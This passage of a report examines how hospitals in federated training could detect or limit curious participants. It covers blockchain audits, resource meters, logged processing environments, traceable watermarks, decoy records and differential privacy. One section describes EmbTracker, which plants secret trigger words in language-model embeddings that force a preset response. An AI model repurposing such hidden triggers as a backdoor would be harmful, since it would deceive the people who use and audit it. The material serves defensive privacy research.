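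A Merkle tree gives the same protection and also lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. The software hashes the four entries separately to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

The hospital sends the root to the coordinator. To prove later that the third entry was in the log, the hospital gives the auditor that entry, $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$, and the auditor recalculates the root. For a log of a million entries, 20 such hashes are enough.

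*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022), an older survey, describes a system that applies this to training data. Each participant regularly builds a Merkle tree from its records and stores the root on a blockchain, so that in a dispute the coordinator can check whether the records have changed. Zhang and Yu note that this system and a similar one make information available for verification but don't address how to verify it.

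### Putting the records on a blockchain

A blockchain is a log that many computers keep jointly, which makes it very hard for any one of them to rewrite. Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, use one to hold the participants and the coordinator to account:

1. A participant reserves a place in the round and pays a deposit.
2. It trains, puts its update in a separate file store and publishes the update's hash on the blockchain.
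3. The coordinator fetches the updates, scores them, averages the ones it accepts and publishes the hash of the next global model.
4. A program on the blockchain returns the deposits for usable updates and pays rewards according to the coordinator's scores.

In a test with 200 participants and 12 rounds, this took 5,026 blockchain transactions. The model files came to 144.9 MiB and stayed in the file store, while their hashes took up 0.163 MiB. The trained model was exactly as accurate as one from ordinary collaborative training. Balla and Lalis ran the blockchain on a local test network, so they didn't measure the delays of a public one.

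This design mainly guards against a dishonest coordinator. An auditor can fetch the stored updates, repeat the averaging and compare the result with the published hash, so the coordinator can't falsify a round without being detected. But a passive attacker would pass the audit, get its deposit back and perhaps earn a reward.

The file store could even make spying easier. If participants can fetch one another's updates from it, hospital A can read hospital B's update directly instead of seeing only the sum of B's and C's. Balla and Lalis acknowledge that updates can leak information and say that a group can add secure aggregation or differential privacy.

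*zkFL-Health* (2025) presents a blockchain scheme for hospitals and other medical institutions. The blockchain holds the round number, hashes of the participants' commitments to their updates, the agreed rules and a proof that the coordinator combined the updates correctly. By default, the scheme assumes that participants are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn about one another. Nothing it stores would expose a participant that did this.

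### Metering processors, memory and electricity

A meter measures how much work a machine does, whether or not any program reports it. If joint training takes 30 one-hour rounds on hospital A's graphics processor but the meter shows 230 busy hours, the hospital has also used the processor for something else. Hu and colleagues' prompting attack would be easy to notice this way because it could take up to 200 hours.

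Shrikanth and colleagues' fastest recovery of other participants' text took 34 seconds, or 0.03% of a 30-hour training run. If the length of honest runs varies by 2%, or 36 minutes, even the 19-minute version of that attack falls within normal variation. An attacker could also train Melis and colleagues' property classifiers on a separate laptop whose usage isn't recorded.

Measuring electricity gives similar proportions. At a steady 400 watts, 30 hours of training uses 12 kilowatt-hours and 34 seconds uses less than 4 watt-hours. Measuring memory is no more helpful for small models, because a spare copy takes up little space. A spare copy of a large language model would be easier to notice in memory, but the hospital can keep it on a disk until the training is over.

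A high reading is also ambiguous, because two hundred extra hours could come from an attack or from the radiology department's own research. The group could agree to reserve one machine at each hospital for joint training, so that any extra hours on it would need explaining. But a hospital could still copy the model to another machine.

The hospital would normally supply the readings too. NVIDIA says each site in FLARE controls its own processors, memory and storage. FLARE's audit log code explicitly leaves out the scheduler's resource checks. An electricity meter at the wall socket doesn't rely on the server's software, but an outsider would have to install and read it.

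It is unclear whether anyone has tested resource meters against curious participants in collaborative training. Kuehne-Schlinkert's timing test, an indirect measure of extra work, often flagged honest participants. A useful test of meters would have to run for weeks, mostly without any attack, on machines as varied as those in real hospitals, to measure how much honest participants' resource use varies.

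### Working on a machine that someone else runs

Hospital A's staff would find it harder to suppress a log if an independent host administered the machine they worked on. Domino, a software company, sells data analysis workspaces that can keep such a log. According to Domino's *Workspace File Access events*, the platform records file reads, writes, creations, deletions and renames, but only on two kinds of storage. The logging adds about 15% to processor use and 10% to memory use, by Domino's own measurements.

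Domino manages the records in its cloud service and keeps them for 30 years. A customer that runs the platform itself manages its own records and decides how long to keep them, so a hospital with its own installation would again control the records that could be used as evidence against it.

If someone copied a model file from one covered folder to another, the log would show that a user had read one file and created another. An attack that loaded the model once and did everything else in memory would leave only a record of the read, and training leaves the same record.

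European law will soon require logs of this kind for some medical research. The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space lets researchers with a permit use patients' data only in a secure processing environment, a computer system with controlled entry and exit. Article 73 requires logs that identify who entered the environment and what they did there. The host must keep these logs for as long as it takes to verify and audit all the processing, and the logs of access for at least a year. The article also requires regular audits, some by outsiders, and an official check that users download only non-personal data.

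The regulation applies from March 2027, and some parts from 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements. Article 73 concerns data that researchers receive under a permit, so it would not by itself oblige hospital A to log what it does with a global model on its own servers.

TEHDAS2, the European project preparing specifications for secure processing environments, doubts that logging everything is wise. Its non-binding *D7.4 Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) calls the duty to record users' activities "highly contentious" and says that very few services are known to do it. TEHDAS2 objects that such logs invade researchers' privacy and produce more data than anyone can easily analyse. They also miss a lot, because a program with a graphical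 interface can manipulate data in memory without leaving a useful trace. TEHDAS2 would rather focus on checking what users export, and keep a copy of every export in case doubts arise later.

Checking exports would make it harder for hospital A's staff to take a file of reconstructed scans out of the environment. It wouldn't stop a researcher from remembering what they read on the screen, such as a name or the yes-or-no result of a membership inference attack. TEHDAS2 considers the screen the least secure part of the environment.

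A stricter arrangement, in which users submit queries instead of working with the data interactively, looks more promising. TEHDAS2 makes a case for such services because the host can record every query and reply. In collaborative training, hospital A's staff would hand their programs to the host, which would run them and keep the code. Even a three-second attack would leave its full code in the record. Somebody would still have to read the code and recognise what it does, and the staff must have no other way to access the model.

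Several such environments could train a model together. TEHDAS2 treats this as an optional feature and expects the authorities or trusted data holders to control every environment involved. The hospitals would no longer run the training on their own machines, much as if they used a cloud provider's trusted hardware.

| Log | Who could alter it | What it covers | Would a copied model file appear? |
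|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's log | The coordinator | Logins, runs and messages | No |
| Training software on hospital A's machine | Hospital A | Commands and training events | No |
| Hospital A's operating system | Hospital A | Programs and files, if switched on | Yes, unless an administrator prevents it |
| Independent host's file log | The host | File operations on covered storage | Yes, on that storage |
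| Independent host's record of submitted programs | The host | All code that users run | Yes, as part of the code |

### Evidence that turns up later

An attacker that leaves no trace while studying the model may still reveal itself by sharing the model or using what it learned.

The coordinator can trace a leaked copy of the global model to the participant that received it if every participant's copy is slightly different. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, which represent each word by a list of numbers. The coordinator trains one list that makes the model give a preset response whenever a word represented by that list occurs. It then assigns each participant a different secret word and, in that participant's copy only, replaces the word's normal list with the trained one. The mark survives because participants train only small parts added to the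 model, not the lists.

The coordinator can test a suspicious model without access to its parameters by asking it questions that contain each participant's word in turn. If one word triggers the preset response at least 90% of the time and no other word does, the coordinator attributes the leak to that word's participant. In the main tests, with ten participants and 11 datasets, the right word triggered the response at least 95% of the time. The marks usually reduced accuracy by no more than one or two points, though the loss was 3.4 points on one set of questions about images.

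*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets aside part of the model's parameters for watermarks. The coordinator averages only the remaining parameters and trains a different watermark into each copy of the model. When Zhao and colleagues tested this method, it fell short of their 90% threshold in four of 14 comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the participants don't know about the marks and don't work together. Two hospitals that compared their copies would see different numbers for some words. A mark also identifies only the copy, so if a thief stole the model from hospital A and published it, the evidence would point to hospital A. A hospital that keeps its copy to itself can still run any of the passive attacks on it, and the mark won't reveal them.

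Decoy records could reveal the use of stolen data. Hospital B might add an invented patient to its training records, with a telephone number that rings in the coordinator's office. A call for that patient would suggest that someone had recovered the record from the shared model or taken it from hospital B's own files. The coordinator would have to rule out theft from the files before accusing anyone, and the call alone might not identify the participant responsible. The decoy would not detect a hospital that recovered the record but never called the number.

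## What protects the other participants when an attack cannot be seen?

A call to a decoy patient would warn hospital B only after its data had leaked, and might never come. To protect its patients from an attack it can't see, hospital B has to limit what the shared model reveals about them. The limit must hold for every possible attack, including unpublished ones, because hospital A chooses its attack in private.

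### A limit on every computation

Differential privacy provides such a limit by adding random noise to the training. Let $M$ be the training procedure, including the noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The survey *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* gives the usual definition. For every set $S$ of possible results,

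$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Including one patient's record makes any result of the training at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance for exceptions, $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection but requires more noise. The allowance $\delta$ should be far below one divided by the number of people protected.

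Suppose hospital A runs a program on its saved models to decide whether the training used a certain patient's record. Let $S$ be the set of training results for which the program answers yes. If it answers yes 1% of the time when the record is absent, it can answer yes at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 1\% + \delta$ of the time when the record is present. A better program or a faster computer only changes $S$, and the formula holds for every $S$.

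If a record has an even chance of being in the training data and $\delta$ is negligible, the best possible attack is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest accuracy the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, the differential privacy guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing. In experiments, real attacks are often much less successful than the guarantee allows, but a better attack might succeed.

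### Adding the noise

Hospital B can add the noise itself before sending its update. It computes a gradient for each patient in a batch and shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit. It then sums the gradients, adds noise to the total and takes a training step.

In the model with one parameter, the patient with a dose of 2 and a test result of 20 had a gradient of 1.2. With a limit of 1, the hospital counts this as 1. Adding or removing any patient then changes the total by at most 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 will often hide that change. In a batch of 500 patients, the same noise shifts the average gradient by only about 0.003, so the hospital can still learn what the patients have in common.

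A patient's record affects many training steps, and each step leaks a little more about it. The privacy limit $\varepsilon$ is therefore useful only if it covers all the rounds together. Hospital A then cannot get around the limit by saving every global model. Altering its own updates does not help either, because hospital B shrinks its gradients and adds noise whatever model it receives.

### The price on the Texas records

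To measure the trade-off, Kuehne-Schlinkert trained a small network on 10,000 records from Texas-100, a set of 67,330 hospital records in 100 classes, and ran a membership inference attack based on the network's error on each record.

| Protection | Accuracy on new records | Attack's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53% | 0.79 |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 42% | 0.55 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 21% | 0.52 |

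Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Most of the protection against this attack came with the first 11 points of lost accuracy. Losing another 21 points added very little protection against it but gave a much stronger guarantee against other attacks.

The training was centralised, with all the records in one place, so the figures don't measure how much the noise would harm a model trained jointly by a group of hospitals. The harm could well be greater, because each hospital would add noise to its own, smaller batches, and the average would contain noise from all of them.

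### Two tests with few participants

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) tested noise in simulated collaborative training. The five participants were care units with 466,351 hospital admissions in total, and the model predicted which patients would die in hospital. With the same noise at every unit, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 1.19 in the emergency department, which had by far the most records, to 9.12 in the labour and delivery unit. Each record in a larger dataset appears in a smaller share of the batches and so leaks less.

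| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting deaths | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Share of deaths the model flagged | 44% | 67% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 22% | 14% |
| F1, which combines the two shares | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Training time | 8 minutes | 34 minutes |

The model ranked patients by risk almost as well as before, but a doctor using it would have seen more false alarms. These figures come from a single run, and the study did not attack the model to see what still leaked.

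The patients' protection is also weaker than the values of $\varepsilon$ suggest. Deaths were rare, so most units created synthetic records by blending the records of patients who had died. In the emergency department, about half the training rows were synthetic, and each real record of a death influenced dozens of them. The guarantee covers one row at a time, so for someone whose data affect $k$ rows, it can be as weak as $k\varepsilon$.

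The noise did far more damage in a contest that NIST held in 2025. Its four participants predicted the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants, with far fewer plants than variants. Attackers had to match each of 73 records to the right participant or to none. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best at the two weaker levels of protection.

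| | No noise | $\varepsilon = 200$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the attacker matched correctly (guessing: about 26%) | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the shared model (guessing: about 25%) | About 93% | 80 to 85% | 16 to 47% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$ the attack failed, but the model was also unusable. De Carvalho Bertoli did not test anything between 10 and 200, so a usable compromise may exist in that range. The model's accuracy was measured in a separate simulation, which used less local training per round than the attacked models received. The attacker was the server, working with one participant, and it could query each participant's own model, which hospital A could not do.

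A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. At $\varepsilon = 200$, for example, a simple attack based on the model's error found none of one participant's 13 training records when it could wrongly flag at most 1% of the other records. An attack that combined eight signals found four.

### The dispute over protecting single records

Hitaj and colleagues argue that protecting single records does not stop their attack, in which a generator learns what another participant's class of images looks like. They also say the attack does not violate differential privacy.

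A differential privacy guarantee can hold for every patient at hospital B while hospital A still learns that B treats cancer patients. Suppose all 10,000 of B's patients have cancer. Removing one leaves 9,999 with cancer, so the shared model hardly changes. Near, Darais and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describe a privacy-preserving analysis as one that reveals useful information about the population. Hitaj and colleagues object that here the "population" is one participant's private collection.

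Their experiments are weaker evidence than this argument. They used very large values of $\varepsilon$ and concede that noise at that level has a questionable effect. When they made $\varepsilon$ small, the generator failed, but the shared model didn't learn either. They expected the attack to work even with better methods that let the model learn at a single-digit $\varepsilon$, but did not test this.

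A privacy guarantee for one record can also be weaker for a person with several records. The photo set had ten photos of each face, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one photo can be as weak as $10\varepsilon$ for the person in them. A hospital whose patients return several times has the same problem.

The limit on single records applies to membership inference, whether the attack is passive or active. It may not prevent property inference, even when the attacker only observes, because thousands of records may share a property.

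### Protecting a whole hospital

Differential privacy can instead protect everything a participant contributes. The formula stays the same, but $D$ and $D'$ differ by all of one hospital's records. Hitaj and colleagues accept that this would stop their attack, but they leave open how to build such a system.

The noise now has to be large because it must hide a whole hospital among a few others. Suppose the three hospitals limit each update to a size of 1 and all take part in each of 50 training rounds. By a standard calculation, reaching $\varepsilon = 2$ with $\delta$ at one in 100,000 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 18 in the total, or about 6 in the average of the three updates. The true average was 0.3, so the noise would be about twenty times larger. With 3,000 hospitals, the noise in the average would be about 0.006.

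Phones have another advantage, because each one joins only a few rounds. A hospital that joins every round leaks something in all of them.

Kuehne-Schlinkert found that noise at this level made training across five industrial sites diverge. The mortality benchmark didn't test it, but estimates that with five participants $\varepsilon$ would be between 100,000 and a million, however much noise they added. That can't be true in general, because enough noise can bring $\varepsilon$ down to any value. The standard calculation gives about 34 for the benchmark's own noise setting and 50 rounds. That is still too high to be a useful guarantee, so the practical conclusion stands.

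Larger groups have done better. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* protected whole participants and found a workable balance between privacy and accuracy near $\varepsilon = 2$ when forecasting COVID-19 in Germany's roughly 400 counties. According to the paper, that value may not carry over to other diseases or models.

Better methods may reduce the noise, but some loss in the model's usefulness is unavoidable. If hospital F is the only children's hospital, protecting it as a whole means the shared model must be nearly the same with or without its data. That keeps hospital A from learning much about F's patients from the model, but it also keeps the model from learning much from F about treating children.

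### What a crowd hides

Secure aggregation hides hospital B's update only from the coordinator. It does not limit hospital A's passive attacks, which start from the global model.

A larger group helps because what remains after the attacker subtracts its own contribution mixes data from more hospitals. Property inference and image reconstruction became less accurate as the number of participants grew. But an unusual word or a rare disease can still stand out in a large mixture.

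Combining updates also fails to hide one participant's update if the others work together. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) considers this extreme case, in which all participants except one collude. Five of six hospitals, for example, could subtract their own updates from the combined update and isolate the sixth's.

If the sixth hospital added the full amount of noise itself, that noise would still protect it. With secure aggregation, each hospital might add only a share of the noise, because the coordinator sees only the total. If six hospitals added equal shares, five colluders could subtract theirs too, leaving noise with only 41% of the intended standard deviation.

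A given level of protection also harms training less when there are more participants. In an older test, *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) trained a system for ordering search results at $\varepsilon = 4.5$. The noise badly hurt training with 10 participants but had little or no effect with 100 or 1,000.

### Defending together

In January 2026, Bai and colleagues proposed CoFedMID, a joint defence against membership inference for participants that trust one another. Each of these participants trains on only some classes of its data in each round, so it uses most records about half as often and the model memorises them less. They divide the classes so that together they still cover all of them. They also add back the skipped records that improve the model most, and train the model to be less confident about those records.

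They also add noise that cancels out in the average, like the secret numbers in secure aggregation, so a curious server sees only distorted updates from them.

Bai and colleagues tested ten participants on CIFAR-100 against seven attacks.

| Members defending | Average AUC of the attacks | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 46% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.52 | 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.51 | 43% |

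This is a much better trade-off than adding noise in the Texas experiment, but the averages include results for attacks that need individual updates, which only the server receives. Hospital A sees the global model, in which the noise has already cancelled out.

A further test attacked the defenders' combined model, which is closer to hospital A's position. With five defenders, the defence reduced the AUC of three of the four attacks to 0.55 or less, but that of the strongest, SeqMIA, fell only from 0.70 to 0.66. The defence was also weaker when two defenders had data very unlike the others'. In that case, one of the server's attacks still reached an AUC of 0.66, down from 0.96 without the defence.

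CoFedMID has no formal guarantee, so a new attack might do better than these attacks. It also assumes that every member of the defending group is honest, but the group can't detect a passive attacker. Hospital A could join the defenders and keep studying the models.

### Noise before, sanctions after

Kuehne-Schlinkert treats noise and detection as complements. Noise is in place before any attack and limits what every attacker can learn. The challenge-response audit can expose some active attackers, but only after those attackers have read the models they received. The group can then expel hospital A and deny it later models, but can't erase what it learned from the earlier ones.

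The threat of expulsion may deter a hospital from tampering with its updates, but it does little to deter a passive attacker. Kuehne-Schlinkert concludes that differential privacy is the only tool that limits what such an attacker learns. Trusted hardware can also prevent hospital A from accessing the model, but that protection ends if someone breaks the hardware's security, whereas the noise added by differential privacy remains in every copy of the model.

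Detection can still help against attacks that are not stopped by adding noise to protect single records. The attacker described by Hitaj and colleagues can learn what a class looks like without breaking the privacy guarantee for any single record, even if it only observes. To get clearer images, it trains its local model on mislabelled imitations of that class. A proof of training could expose this if the group had fixed the training data beforehand.

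Adding noise to updates also makes honest ones vary more, so a coordinator that inspects them will find it harder to spot an altered one. The challenge-response audit avoids this problem because participants compute their answers, without added noise, from the coordinator's records. A group that relies on inspecting updates would have to measure its false-positive rate again with the noise added.
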